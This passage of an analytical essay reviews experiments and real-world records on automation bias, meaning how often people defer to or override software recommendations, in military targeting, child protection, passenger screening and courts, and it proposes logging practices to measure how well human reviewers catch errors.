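Kahn and colleagues suggest that West Point's military and AI education protected the cadets, but accept that they cannot prove it. The cadets were also much better at the task. The public's practice score of 52 percent was close to chance, and people who are guessing have little reason to prefer their own answers to anyone else's. The model adjusts for practice scores, but five rounds give only a crude measure of skill.

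The groups differed in other ways too. The cadets were 72 percent male, compared with 43 percent of the public, and more of them studied science or engineering. They all attended one American institution, while the public sample came from nine countries, including Russia and China. The cadets also took the test three years later, after chatbots had become common. The researchers argue that the delay doesn't matter because identifying an aircraft requires no knowledge of technology. That is true of the first answer, but three years of chatbot mistakes might well affect how people respond to an AI that contradicts them. When asked whether AI is more accurate than humans, more cadets disagreed than agreed, while the public clearly leaned toward agreeing.

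The full 2022 survey is better evidence about skill and experience because it covered about 9,000 adults. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) found that people who got every practice round wrong later changed their answers in more than 25 percent of trials with AI advice, compared with about 18 percent for people with perfect practice scores. The exception was advice from a well-tested human analyst, which persuaded people about 24 percent of the time regardless of their skill. If targeting analysts behave the same way, the Israeli engineers who reassured them by showing that a respected officer had already looked at a nomination may have influenced skilled analysts as much as unskilled ones.

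People with some familiarity with AI were the most likely to switch their answers on the AI's advice. Horowitz and Kahn measured familiarity with an index that combined quiz answers, programming experience, use of AI products and exposure to news about AI. The chance of switching was 20 percent at the bottom of the index, 25 percent for people with some background and 16 percent at the top. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how much they know. The higher rate in the middle is worrying for armed forces because a short course might move a wary analyst there and make her more compliant. The fall at the top is less certain because few respondents had much expertise, and only 25 answered both quiz questions correctly.

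Some switches also corrected mistakes, because the adviser was right half the time. Among people who had done poorly in practice, about half the switches by those with little AI background corrected an error and the rest introduced one. For those with the most background, nearly 70 percent were corrections. They evidently chose better when to switch, which a lower switching rate alone would not have shown.

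### The robot and the drone

In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024), Holbrook, Holman, Clingo and their co-authors gave participants simulated control of an armed drone. According to The Engineer's *Study shows alarming level of trust in AI for life and death*, participants briefly saw eight target photographs marked friend or foe, then had to decide quickly whether to strike individual targets. An AI, in the form of a robot, gave a second opinion. The researchers warned participants that the AI could be wrong but did not tell them that its advice was random.

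In two experiments, with 135 and 423 participants, two-thirds of the participants let the robot influence their decisions. First choices were right about 70 percent of the time, but final choices only about 50 percent, no better than chance, according to UC Merced's *Study*, an article from Holbrook's university. In the first experiment, it made no difference whether the robot was in the room or on a screen.

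Carelessness is an unlikely explanation. Before the simulation, the researchers showed participants pictures of civilians, including children, and of the aftermath of a drone strike, and urged them not to kill innocent people by mistake. Interviews and surveys afterwards suggested that participants took the decisions seriously.

Part of the gap between this result and West Point's arises because two-thirds is a share of people, while 3.9 and 8.3 percent are shares of trials. Someone who defers to the machine in one trial out of ten has a 65 percent chance of doing so at least once in ten trials. But occasional deference could not have reduced accuracy from 70 to 50 percent, so the drone participants must have deferred often.

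The differences between the tasks probably explain more. The cadets could compare the aircraft with a guide to three definite features. The drone participants had to remember which of several briefly shown pictures belonged to the enemy, so they could reasonably doubt their faint memories when the robot disagreed. The cadets had also learned from the practice rounds how good they were, whereas the drone participants never found out whether their final choices were correct and so could not discover that the robot was useless.

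The samples also matter, but they can't explain the whole difference. Members of the public in the aircraft test did barely better than chance, yet on the same rough assumptions as before, they abandoned a correct answer in only about a third of the trials where the AI wrongly contradicted them. This suggests that the same person might resist the software when it draws a box around a lorry she can see, but defer to it when it scores a man she knows only from phone records. No one appears to have tested the same people on both kinds of target.

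### Newer trials with military participants

*Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, by Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues, reports an experiment in which Australian officer cadets almost completely ignored machine advice. In August and September 2024, 81 cadets each watched 12 video clips of about 20 seconds as the gunner of a remote weapon protecting a patrol. A stranger appeared, carrying for example a rifle or a camera, and the cadet could shoot only after positively identifying hostile intent. Some clips had labels imitating the output of image-recognition software, and some of those labels were wrong.

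Neither correct nor incorrect labels had a statistically significant effect on the cadets' decisions. This is reassuring for one series of clips, in which the cadets decided well without help, but in the other they made many mistakes. If the published model is a standard logit, its estimates for the clearer footage imply that the cadets decided correctly about 93 percent of the time when the stranger had a rifle but only about 29 percent when he had a camera. Correct labels did not reliably stop them from shooting a man with a camera. With so few participants, the researchers could have missed a moderate effect.

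Dobos and colleagues think the cadets may have discounted the labels because the instructions warned that they could be wrong. But the drone participants received a similar warning and followed the robot anyway. Dobos and colleagues also suggest that people prefer what they can see for themselves, which seems a stronger explanation. The Australian cadets had the video in front of them as they decided.

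In the largest military trial, conducted for *Black Box Warfare* (2026), Ryan Shandler, Michael Gross and Yahli Shereshevsky built a replica of a real targeting system and tested it in two experiments on 2,015 Israeli military personnel. Shereshevsky (2026) reports in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the software, especially if many civilians were likely to die. More detailed information removed the gap. He reports no evidence of automation bias in this setting, but cautions that this is a single study with clear limitations.

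This finding and the accounts of officers who said they approved Lavender's targets in seconds could both be accurate, although they are hard to reconcile. The experiments compared approval of a machine's targets with approval of a human's. If participants approved 90 percent of the human's nominations and 80 percent of the machine's, that would count as algorithm aversion, even though they approved most of the machine's nominations. The participants also knew that researchers were studying them, and a soldier aware of the criticism of Lavender might want to look careful.

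Participants' feelings about the enemy may also have affected their decisions. A reader who had gone through the paper's tables commented beneath Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026) that vengeful participants approved more strikes. If so, this supports the view of the Israeli officer B., who put more trust in statistics than in a grieving soldier. A unit's losses could then change how often it rejects targets, even if the software stayed the same.

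In these experiments, senior officers have so far answered questions about trust but have not reviewed targets. In *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko (2026) surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023 about AI in strategic decisions. He used a conjoint experiment, which shows people invented options with randomly varied features and estimates from their choices how much each feature matters. The officers' trust depended on a combination of technical, operational and oversight considerations. In an earlier article, *Trust but verify*, Lushenko (2024) reported that American service members doubted the merits of partnering with machines in a hypothetical war against a near-equal enemy.

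These answers make it less likely that officers are too impressed by the technology to question it, but they are weak evidence of how the officers would handle a queue of target nominations. The artillery targeter who ended up accepting whatever Maven showed him was sceptical at first.

### What the experiments leave out

In the identification and strike experiments, no commander was waiting for the participants' answers. Participants faced no penalty for rejecting the advice and did not have to give a written reason. They had no quota, and no superior demanded more targets. This probably makes rejection easier in the laboratory than in a unit, but analysts in some units might be under pressure to reject targets, for instance if a lawyer questions every approval.

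The advice was also wrong far more often than armed forces say their software is. In the aircraft and drone experiments, it was right half the time on a two-way question, which is no better than chance. A participant who ignored it would have been acting sensibly rather than showing algorithm aversion, although she couldn't have known this.

Real reviewers are more likely to face software that is usually right. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera that reported more errors of automation bias when people used a consistently accurate aid than when they used one whose accuracy varied. A reviewer who has passed 200 good nominations in a row may look less closely at the next one. Ten aircraft or a dozen video clips are too few to produce that habit. The aircraft test also could not detect errors of omission, where someone fails to act because the machine raised no alarm. Such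 errors can lead to missed threats, and also to wrongful strikes if an analyst assumes that the software would have warned her about a school.

The experiment's largest gap may be its omission of unit procedures. Kahn and colleagues say that standing procedures could instruct personnel to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants. The fault would then lie in senior officers' decisions rather than in the operator's bias, and the experiment could not detect it. They seem to interpret Lavender this way. They doubt the early reports that operators had only seconds to decide, and think the system's use reflected the confidence levels Israeli commanders had accepted. If they are right, a reviewer as sceptical as the West Point cadets could still have approved the same targets.

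They suggest testing this in laboratory experiments with teams. One team could work under a rule that a high score is sufficient, and another under a rule that someone must find separate evidence. Each reviewer would need to answer to a superior who wants targets and to review a few hundred nominations, only a handful of which are wrong.

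## Experiments on what the reviewer is shown

A requirement to find separate evidence helps only if the reviewer can access that evidence and has time to read it. Her screen may show a recommendation alone, a score, a machine-written explanation, or source material she can check. Researchers have compared these displays mostly in medicine, hiring, fact-checking and other civilian work, so conclusions about targeting are inferences from those results.

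### Explanations and source text

Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *To Believe or Not To Believe*, asked 162 Americans to check answers that an AI had extracted from science news articles, such as where a study took place or what it found. They made about 30 percent of the answers wrong but plausible. One group could consult the full article, another saw only the three paragraphs that a search program ranked most relevant, and a third saw only a language model's explanation of the answer.

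The last two rows of the table are calculated from the published averages, assuming that exactly 30 percent of the answers were wrong.

| | Full article | Three passages | Machine explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time for a correct judgement | 45.8 seconds | 33.0 seconds | 25.4 seconds |
| Judgements that were correct | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Answers accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
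| Wrong answers caught | 74% | 81% | 41% |
| Right answers rejected | 9% | 16% | 2% |

The groups did not differ significantly in overall accuracy, and they were about equally confident. But people who read the explanation missed more than half of the wrong answers. The researchers had asked the model to justify each answer, and they kept the explanations that gave reasons the answer was wrong. Explanations that always supported the answer might have misled people even more.

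An armed force that judged displays by overall accuracy could easily choose the wrong one. Suppose reviewers catch and reject the same shares as in the table, but only 100 of 1,000 nominations are wrong. Reviewers shown the explanation get about 92 percent of their decisions right, compared with 89 percent for the full source and 84 percent for the passages. But they pass about 60 wrong nominations, compared with 26 for the full source and 19 for the passages. The explanation has the highest overall accuracy because most nominations are right and it makes reviewers accept more nominations, both right and wrong.

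Other recent experiments also found that explanations make people more likely to accept advice without making them better at spotting errors. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations increased the share of people who followed correct advice from 69.9 to 74.6 percent. The share who overrode wrong advice was 40.0 percent without explanations and 37.7 percent with them, not a significant difference. People did override wrong advice measurably less often when it was broken down by type of input. Displays that list separate verdicts from imagery and phone data risk the same effect, because a reviewer may treat the verdicts as independent evidence.

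*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) summarises a large controlled experiment, presented in 2025, in which explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers. People tended to rely less on wrong answers when sources were cited or the explanations were visibly inconsistent. An analyst might similarly benefit from seeing contradictions in a machine's reasons, so editing those reasons into a fluent paragraph could remove a useful clue.

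In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) reached a milder conclusion about explanations. Their 208 participants decided whether to use an AI's verdict on a factual claim or do more research. They used the verdict 73 percent of the time when it was right and 36 percent when it was wrong, and explanations made no significant difference to either figure. The evidence was one click away on the same screen, which may have protected participants from being misled. But explanations partly replaced reading the evidence. Participants opened all of it 83 percent of the time without an explanation and only 55 to 57 percent of the time with one.

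### When an explanation makes checking cheaper

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) offers a theory that fits most of these results. It argues that an explanation improves decisions only if it helps a person verify the machine's answer, and that it makes little difference whether the explanation faithfully describes how the machine reached that answer.

Their clearest example is a maze. If an AI outputs only that there is a way through, a person has to trust it or solve the maze herself. If it highlights the path, she can check whether the path crosses a wall. By contrast, if software highlights the words that led it to classify a hotel review as fake, she learns what influenced the software but still can't tell whether the review is fake.

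Fok and Weld listed 29 earlier comparisons and asked whether the person and the AI together did better than either alone. The pair did better in all five comparisons where the explanation let the person check the AI's answer, but in only three of the other 24. In those three, a confidence score without an explanation also produced the improvement. The pattern is impressive, although Fok and Weld classified the explanations themselves, presumably knowing how each experiment had turned out.

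Most explanations of a person's score would resemble the highlighted words. "Changed address four times" explains why the software scored the farmer's cousin highly, but an analyst could confirm every move and still not know whether he is a fighter. A link to a recorded order in his voice would be more like the path through the maze. Fok and Weld also point out that a highlighted path hitting a wall doesn't prove the maze has no exit. Likewise, an analyst who finds that the voice is someone else's has not proved that the cousin is a civilian, though the law doesn't require her to prove it.

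### Evidence that people open but do not use

*Automation bias and verification complexity* (Lyell and Coiera, 2017) reviewed 40 studies, six of them from health care. It found automation bias in single tasks, typically diagnosis, where the machine's answer was complex to check, a difficulty called verification complexity. This challenged the common view that the bias arises only when people juggle several tasks. Few of the studies reported whether the bias was statistically significant compared with unaided work, so the review is better evidence of where the bias occurs than of how large it is.

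Reviewers may follow a wrong recommendation even when they can easily check it against a reliable source. In *Reduced Verification of Medication Alerts Increases Prescribing Errors* (2019), 120 senior medical students prescribed drugs on a simulated system with a built-in reference book. The researchers warned them that the system's alerts could be wrong and told them to trust the book if the two disagreed. Students spent 34 percent of their time in the book when they had no alerts, 18 percent when the alerts were correct, and 27 percent when they were wrong. Of those who opened the page contradicting a false alarm, 46 percent still followed the alarm.

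Students who avoided mistakes spent a larger share of their time reading. This may be because reading helped, or because careful students read more and made fewer mistakes. A log showing that an analyst opened the drone footage would therefore be weak evidence that she examined it.

*What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* distinguishes people who don't check contrary evidence available to them from people who know about it and follow the machine anyway. Making the evidence easier to reach could help the first group, but the second already has it. Some of the students may belong to neither group, since they could have looked at the page without taking in the warning.

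Doctors can also be misled when they can see the evidence themselves. *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025) reviews 35 experiments with 19,774 participants in total. In one of them, by Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists read mammograms alongside a category suggested by software. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from about 82 to 46 percent among the most experienced radiologists and from 80 to 20 percent among the least experienced. They could see the image, but interpreting it took judgement. An analyst trying to identify a blurred lorry may be in the same position, even with the original footage.

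Romeo and Conti conclude that explanations often make a system more acceptable without making decisions more accurate, and that designers should instead get users to verify its output. Their search terms included "automation bias" and "over-reliance", so they may have missed experiments in which people handled machine advice well. Verification is also hard to encourage. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, an earlier report on the medical students, notes that the remedies researchers had tried, including ones aimed at verification, had achieved little.

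A reviewer also cannot rely on how certain she feels. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* describes an experiment by Ong and colleagues in which clinicians worked on difficult eye cases with and without a chatbot. They felt more confident and found the work easier with the chatbot, even when they changed a right answer to a wrong one.

### What a score leaves out

A score is calibrated if it matches how often the software is right, so that 90 of every 100 nominations scored at 90 percent are correct. People respond even to uncalibrated scores. Warren and colleagues varied the AI's stated certainty independently of whether its verdict was right, and participants used the verdict 63 percent of the time when certainty was high and 47 percent when it was low. A score from 1 to 100 may only rank people, in which case a man scored at 80 is more suspicious than one scored at 60, but neither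 number gives the chance that he is a fighter.

Even a correct accuracy figure can mislead a reviewer who doesn't know the base rate, which is the share of combatants among the people the software examines. Suppose a classifier examines 10,000 people, 2 percent of whom are combatants. It flags 95 percent of the combatants (its sensitivity) and clears 95 percent of everyone else (its specificity).

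| | Combatants | Others | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People examined | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |
| Flagged | 190 | 490 | 680 |
| Cleared | 10 | 9,310 | 9,320 |

Only 190 of the 680 flags are right, or about 28 percent. An officer could truthfully tell the reviewer that the software was 95 percent accurate, and the reviewer would probably draw the wrong conclusion. If *s* is the sensitivity, *c* the specificity and *p* the base rate, the share of flags that are right is *sp* / [*sp* + (1 − *c*)(1 − *p*)]. With the same classifier, this share rises to 68 percent if a tenth of the people are combatants and to 95 percent if half are.

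The share of flags that are correct also depends on the threshold. If a stricter threshold flags 60 percent of combatants and 0.5 percent of other people, 71 percent of its flags are correct, but the software misses 80 combatants instead of 10. A reviewer who sees only the word "combatant" beside a name can't tell which threshold was used.

The example also shows how much a check can improve accuracy. Suppose half of the 10,000 people are women, all the combatants are men, and civilian men and women are wrongly flagged at the same rate. Confirming that each flagged person is male, as Lavender's reviewers did, removes 250 wrong flags and raises the share of correct flags from 28 to 44 percent. Checking against a second source that is as accurate as the first but makes unrelated errors would raise it from 28 to 88 percent. A second program trained on the same phone records would help much less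 because it would tend to make the same mistakes.

The 90 percent figure for Lavender avoids part of this problem, because it reportedly measured the share of flags that were correct. But that share would fall if the army ran the software on a population where fighters were rarer.

Combining several facts into one score may also discourage checking. In *Check the box!*, Romeo and Conti report an experiment in which 93 people used an AI dashboard to choose job candidates. Participants checked less when they saw a single matching score than when they saw separate scores for education, skills and personality, although their decisions were no worse. A warning about system errors made people check more. Those who received it spent an average of 74 seconds on one set of detailed pages, compared with 48 seconds for those who did not. Telling people that they were responsible for the decision had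 no significant effect on checking, so commanders may achieve less by reminding analysts of their responsibility than by telling them how the software fails.

### Judging before seeing the advice

Another approach changes when the reviewer sees the recommendation. Romeo and Conti report that when Agudo and colleagues (2024) had people assess whether a defendant was guilty, those who saw the AI's assessment first were significantly more likely to agree with it when it was wrong. Cabitza and colleagues (2023) found a similar effect among radiologists and cardiologists. But seeing the AI's answer first also improved their diagnoses overall, while some of those who judged first clung to their original answer.

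Buçinca and colleagues (2021) tested three ways of making people think before accepting advice, including requiring an initial answer. As a group, these methods reduced reliance on wrong advice more than explanations did. Participants found them more demanding and preferred the simpler displays, which is a reason not to choose a targeting display based on analysts' preferences.

In a small experiment by Cao and colleagues (2023), people who had longer to study a problem before seeing the AI's suggestion trusted their own judgement more, while those who had less time to decide afterwards were more influenced by the suggestion. The West Point cadets tested by Kahn and colleagues answered before they saw any advice, so their low rate of switching to wrong answers may not apply to a reviewer who first sees a lorry in a box already labelled "rocket launcher".

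A unit could ask an analyst to describe the lorry before showing her the label. She would still know that something had drawn attention to this footage, unless the unit mixed in footage the software had not flagged. The method would be harder to use for the cousin, because few people could form an independent view of him from weeks of raw phone records.

### Items that could disprove a nomination

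None of these experiments tested a complete targeting display, but they suggest checking whether each item on such a display would look different if the nomination were wrong. Maven's boxes and rankings can direct an analyst to evidence, but they would look the same if the software had made a mistake.

| Nomination | Items that could disprove it | Items that mostly repeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Lorry labelled "rocket launcher" | Original footage, including the hour before; an image from another type of sensor | The box, the label, the confidence value |
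| Cousin with a high score | Recordings in the original language; evidence of who carried the phone; innocent reasons for his moves | A list of the factors that raised the score; a second score based on the same phone records |
| Building listed as a weapons store | A recent image; the original source and its date; remarks by other analysts | The old database entry; a drafted justification that cites it |

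The analyst can use the error rate for similar nominations to decide how much evidence she should want before accepting the flag. The rate belongs in neither column because it can't show that a particular man is a civilian.

Warren and colleagues describe another approach, in which the display presents the evidence for and against each possibility without recommending one. For the building, it might put the old report of weapons beside last week's image of a water tank. Somebody would still have to search for that image, and a search based on the phrase "weapons store" will tend to return documents that mention weapons.

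Irons and colleagues' participants had an advantage that many analysts lack, because the article always contained the right answer. In the cousin's case, there may be no record that settles the matter. Irons and colleagues suspect that people leaned towards rejecting an answer when the three passages were not enough to check it. That tendency was a drawback in their task because it meant rejecting correct answers, but the law requires it of an analyst who cannot tell whether a man is a fighter.

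## Records from professions that count overrides

The people in these experiments knew that their answers would harm nobody. Child-protection workers, airline passenger screeners and judges make decisions with real consequences, and there are records of what some of them did after seeing a software recommendation. No armed force appears to have published comparable records.

### Wrong scores at a child-protection hotline

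In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, hotline workers take calls about suspected child abuse or neglect and decide whether the county should investigate. In August 2016 the county gave them a tool that condenses hundreds of items of data about a family into a score from 1 to 20. The score reflects how likely the children are to be removed from home or to be the subject of another call.

Some of the scores were wrong, mainly because a fault made database queries return zeros. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the scores and compared them with the scores workers had seen and the decisions they had made up to December 2017. The fault gave the researchers evidence they could not ethically have created by showing workers false scores on purpose.

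If a child's score for removal from home was 18 or more, the tool labelled the call a "mandatory screen-in", but the worker could still decline to investigate with a supervisor's approval. Workers overrode the label and declined to investigate 34 percent of these calls. When the label came from a wrong score, they overrode it 43 percent of the time.

The 34 percent override rate covers both right and wrong labels, so the rate for right labels must have been lower. If a tenth of the labels were wrong, workers overrode 33 percent of the right ones, and if three-tenths were wrong, 30 percent. They could tell wrong labels from right ones to some extent, but they still followed 57 percent of the wrong ones. Following a wrong label was not always a mistake, because most of the errors in the scores were small, and a family that should have scored 17 may well have needed a visit.

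Workers were better at noticing scores that were too low. Among calls with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60 percent of those that should have scored higher and about 30 percent of the rest. Their suspicions seem to have been justified, because the county offered services to more than half of the underestimated families it investigated, compared with 15 percent of the others it investigated. Some scores may have changed on recalculation only because the county had since learned more about the family, so workers may seem to have caught a few errors that did not exist at the time. De-Arteaga and colleagues think these changes mattered less than the zeros.

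De-Arteaga and colleagues attribute much of the workers' success to the information they had besides the tool's score. Workers had the details of the call and could open the county's records, which still showed earlier reports about a family when the tool wrongly counted none. The workers had also learned to make these decisions before the tool existed, and the researchers question whether newer staff would do as well. The tool gave no reasons for its scores. If it had listed its inputs, someone might have spotted the incorrect zeros, but workers might also have trusted the list and stopped opening the records.

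The county made it harder to reject a high score than a low one. A worker needed a supervisor's approval to drop a call with the mandatory label, but could investigate a family with the lowest score without asking anyone. Before the county introduced the tool, workers dropped 42 percent of the calls that would have qualified for the label, compared with 29 percent afterwards. The approval rule probably contributed to the fall, but the scores were introduced at the same time, so the two effects can't be separated from the records. The published figures also count only final decisions, so they don't distinguish workers who agreed with the tool from those who disagreed but did not want to bother a supervisor, or who asked and were refused.

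This unequal rule makes some sense in child protection, because an unnecessary visit usually does less harm than leaving a child in danger. In targeting, the same reasoning supports requiring approval for a strike, which nobody can undo. A targeting cell that copied the county's rule would instead let an analyst forward a low-scoring man without approval but require her to ask an officer before dropping a high-scoring one.

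### Airline passengers

European Union law requires member states to screen airline bookings for signs of terrorism and serious crime. Software compares each booking with watch lists and with preset criteria, such as an unusually long and expensive route. Staff in a national Passenger Information Unit must review every match before passing it to the police or another authority. The first two rows of the table come from the European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2020), and the last row is calculated from them.

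| | 2018 | 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Passengers flagged by software | 0.25% | 0.59% |
| Passengers passed on after individual review | 0.04% | 0.11% |
| Share of flags rejected | 84% | 81% |

For every million passengers in 2019, the software flagged about 5,900, and reviewers cleared 4,800 of them. In case C-817/19, the Court of Justice of the European Union (2022) said that "at least five out of six" matches in the two years were incorrect, a slightly higher share than the 2019 figures support. The court upheld the screening law but ruled that the system's suitability essentially depends on this human review working properly.

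These reviewers evidently can reject a flag, and the law helps them. According to the Court, a unit may pass on a match only if the review leaves a reasonable suspicion. If the reviewer and the software disagree, the authorities must prefer the reviewer's conclusion. Many of the false matches are probably also easy to recognise, for example when a passenger shares a name with someone on a watch list. A score based on phone calls is much harder to disprove.

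The Court also ruled out self-learning software that changes its own criteria without human review. It reasoned that people might be unable to work out why such a program had flagged a passenger, which could make the individual review redundant. Analysts face the same difficulty with newer targeting software.

A rejection rate of 81 percent can include correct matches, so it is not the software's error rate. Some countries tell their units not to forward matches for offences outside the law's scope, even if the software has correctly identified a wanted person. The European Commission warns that the national statistics are not fully standardised. It used case studies to show that the screening was useful, but the EDPB, the EU's data-protection board, objected that these were few compared with the mass of data processed. Verfassungsblog (2023), a legal commentary site, notes that the Court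 never said how many false positives would be too many.

### Judges, and whether overrides help

Judges also often depart from software recommendations. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI in courts, reports that judges given recommendations from the PSA, a risk assessment for defendants awaiting trial, followed them 70 percent of the time. It also reports that studies published in 2025 found frequent overrides.

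A 2025 study in the review compared 62 judges with an algorithm's recommendations and found that some did better. The review suggests that these judges may be better at picking out what matters in the additional information they have. Other overrides may introduce bias. Stevenson and Doleac (2024) found that a convict's age, marital status, employment and race predicted when judges departed from an algorithm's sentencing advice, and that Black convicts tended to receive longer sentences. A military log could similarly show whether reviewers give old men the benefit of the doubt but deny it to young men with the same evidence against them.

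Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, doubts that such review protects people. He surveyed 41 laws, proposals, guidance documents and manuals that call for human oversight, and compared them with research on how people use algorithms. He concludes that people cannot reliably do what these policies require. He argues that the policies therefore make faulty software look acceptable and let agencies and vendors shift blame to junior staff, much as Elish describes.

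The Allegheny workers are a partial counterexample to Green's conclusion, though his survey included documents about the same tool. They show that people can catch some of a machine's errors in real work. But they left 57 percent of the wrong mandatory labels in place, which hardly makes them a reliable safeguard, so a weaker form of his conclusion still holds.

Green would keep human review, but he proposes that an agency first justify using the algorithm in writing, with evidence that the planned oversight works, and then obtain public approval. By that standard, an armed force would have to show how many errors its reviewers catch, not just give an assurance that a human reviews each nomination. Public approval would be difficult for secret software, since disclosure could teach an enemy how to avoid detection, but a legislative committee could examine the evidence in private.

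### How a targeting cell differs

| | Child-protection hotline | Passenger screening | Targeting cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence besides the flag | The call and the county's records | Booking details and watch-list entries | Anything from original footage to nothing |
| Time | Enough to inspect the records | Airlines send data 24 to 48 hours before departure | From seconds to hours, by Israeli accounts |
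| Cost of delay | A child may remain in danger | A suspect may travel unchecked | A target may move or attack, though a building can usually wait |
| Feedback | A social worker visits the family | Police may question or arrest the passenger | A strike may destroy the evidence |
| Appeal | The visit comes before the county opens a case | A court can examine the grounds and evidence | None before the strike |

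The time reviewers have could affect how many recommendations they override, even if the evidence is the same. *Discretion in the Loop* (2025), a study of algorithm-assisted college advising, cites a finding by Snyder and colleagues that people rely on algorithms when they have to decide quickly.

The sharpest difference is in the feedback each decision produces. When an Allegheny worker sends someone to a family, the visit produces new evidence about whether the call was serious, but an army that kills a man because software identified him as a fighter may record him as a dead fighter for the same reason. Suppose reviewers approve 900 nominations, 90 of them wrong, and investigators later discover 9 of the 90 wrongful strikes. The records then show an error rate of 1 percent when the real rate is 10 percent. If engineers retrain the software on those records, they will teach it that the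 other 81 wrong targets were correct.

Civilian agencies also get incomplete feedback. The county may hear nothing more about a child it wrongly left at home, and a court never learns what a detained defendant would have done if released. But in targeting, the missing feedback is likely to distort an army's view of its mistakes in one direction. If a reviewer wrongly rejects a rocket launcher as a target, her own side may find out when it fires, but if she wrongly approves a strike on a farmhouse, perhaps only the family's neighbours will know. An army that learns only from the mistakes it notices will conclude that its reviewers reject too many targets.

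### What a military would have to log

To produce figures like Allegheny's, an armed force would need to record:

- how many people or objects the software examined, which version it was and what threshold applied
- the nomination exactly as the reviewer saw it, including the score
- a code for the reviewer and the order of her decisions
- what evidence she opened, how long she took, what she decided and why
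- any request for a superior's approval, and the answer
- any later nomination of the same target
- what an independent check found, with "unresolved" as a possible result

Saving the original display matters because engineers may be unable to reconstruct it later. De-Arteaga and colleagues could not determine what the faulty tool would have shown for calls made before its launch. Recording the order of decisions would show whether a reviewer questions the software less as she gets used to it. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) therefore classifies studies by how many decisions each person made and whether the researchers measured how behavior changed with repeated exposure.

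The reasons for overrides matter because a reviewer can reject a nomination without doubting the software. Allegheny's workers could drop a high-scoring call because the county had recently investigated the family. A military log that did not separate "too many civilians nearby" from "he is not a fighter" would overstate how often analysts corrected the machine.

The independent check is the hardest item, but a sample would be enough. Suppose reviewers pass 900 nominations and reject 100. A second team that cannot see those decisions rechecks 100 of the passed nominations and finds 8 wrong nominations, then rechecks 50 of the rejected ones and finds 30 wrong nominations. Scaled up, that makes 72 wrong nominations among those passed and 60 among those rejected. The reviewers caught 60 of 132 wrong nominations, or 45 percent, and rejected 40 of 868 right ones, or about 5 percent. The 45 percent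 corresponds to the 43 percent in Allegheny. Samples this small would give only a rough estimate, since the 8 could easily have been 4 or 15.

For planned targets, the second team could do this before the strike, while the evidence still exists and there is time to correct an error. The team would also need permission to leave a case unresolved. If it recorded men as fighters whenever it could not clear them, it would repeat in the log the mistake it was supposed to find.

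Requiring such a log would not guarantee that it was useful. EU law requires Passenger Information Units to keep records of their processing for five years and make them available to an independent supervisor. The Commission found that three member states had not correctly adopted the rules on what the logs must contain, and that three others had extended the purposes for which the logs could be used. Wider use could be especially damaging in a targeting cell, because reviewers would have another reason to approve targets if commanders checked the log to see who approved the most.

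## Studies of lost skill among people who rely on automation

If an armed force kept such a log for several years, it could also check whether its reviewers were getting worse at catching errors. A reviewer can overturn a nomination only if she can judge the target without the software, and she may lose that ability if the software does most of the judging.

Suppose an analyst spent years searching drone footage for rocket launchers before her unit acquired software that draws boxes around them. She now looks mainly at the boxes, so she gets less practice at searching. She also gets less feedback, because a colleague could correct her when she mistook a lorry for a launcher, but when she accepts a box she makes no guess of her own to correct. Her unit may start hiring people who can maintain the software instead of people who can recognise irrigation pipes from the air. Its newest analysts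 may never have searched footage unaided. A refresher course might restore the experienced analyst's skill, but a newcomer would have to learn it from the beginning.

*Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes the same process in air defence. John Hawley is an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who had worked with the Patriot missile system for more than 35 years. He writes that when automation moves people from controlling a system to monitoring it, they notice abnormal events later and take longer to respond. Over time they may lose basic proficiency, as pilots do when they rely too much on automated flight controls. He also rejects the common belief that automation reduces the need for expertise, because operators have to understand how the software reaches its decisions to know when to intervene.

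### Patriot in 2003

Patriot tracks aircraft and missiles by radar and fires missiles at them. In semi-automatic mode, it fires only if an operator authorises it. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it, and the crew has few opportunities to influence what happens before it fires.

Engineers adapted Patriot's automatic mode from Safeguard, a system built in the 1970s to stop nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot worked much lower, where aircraft were easier to misidentify, and the Army at first told crews not to use the automatic mode. During the 1991 Gulf War they used it against Iraqi Scud missiles, which arrived too quickly for people to manage each step of an interception. According to Hawley, the Army came home overconfident. It then cut operators' training and staffed the crews with less experienced people. Hawley had warned about relying on the automatic mode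 in 1992, in an unpublished paper, but his warning had no effect.

Early on 23 March 2003, a Patriot battery in Kuwait destroyed a British Tornado returning from a mission over Iraq and killed both crew members. *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), the Ministry of Defence's summary of the British inquiry, reports that Patriot's computer had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar. The classification criteria were very broad because they covered the many such missiles worldwide, not just the threat from Iraq. The Tornado met them as it began descending towards its base.

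Two identification checks could have prevented the mistake. The Tornado's transponder should have answered Patriot's encrypted signal but didn't, probably because of a power failure that the aircrew couldn't see. All coalition aircraft also used an unencrypted code, but the battery had not loaded the codes needed to check it.

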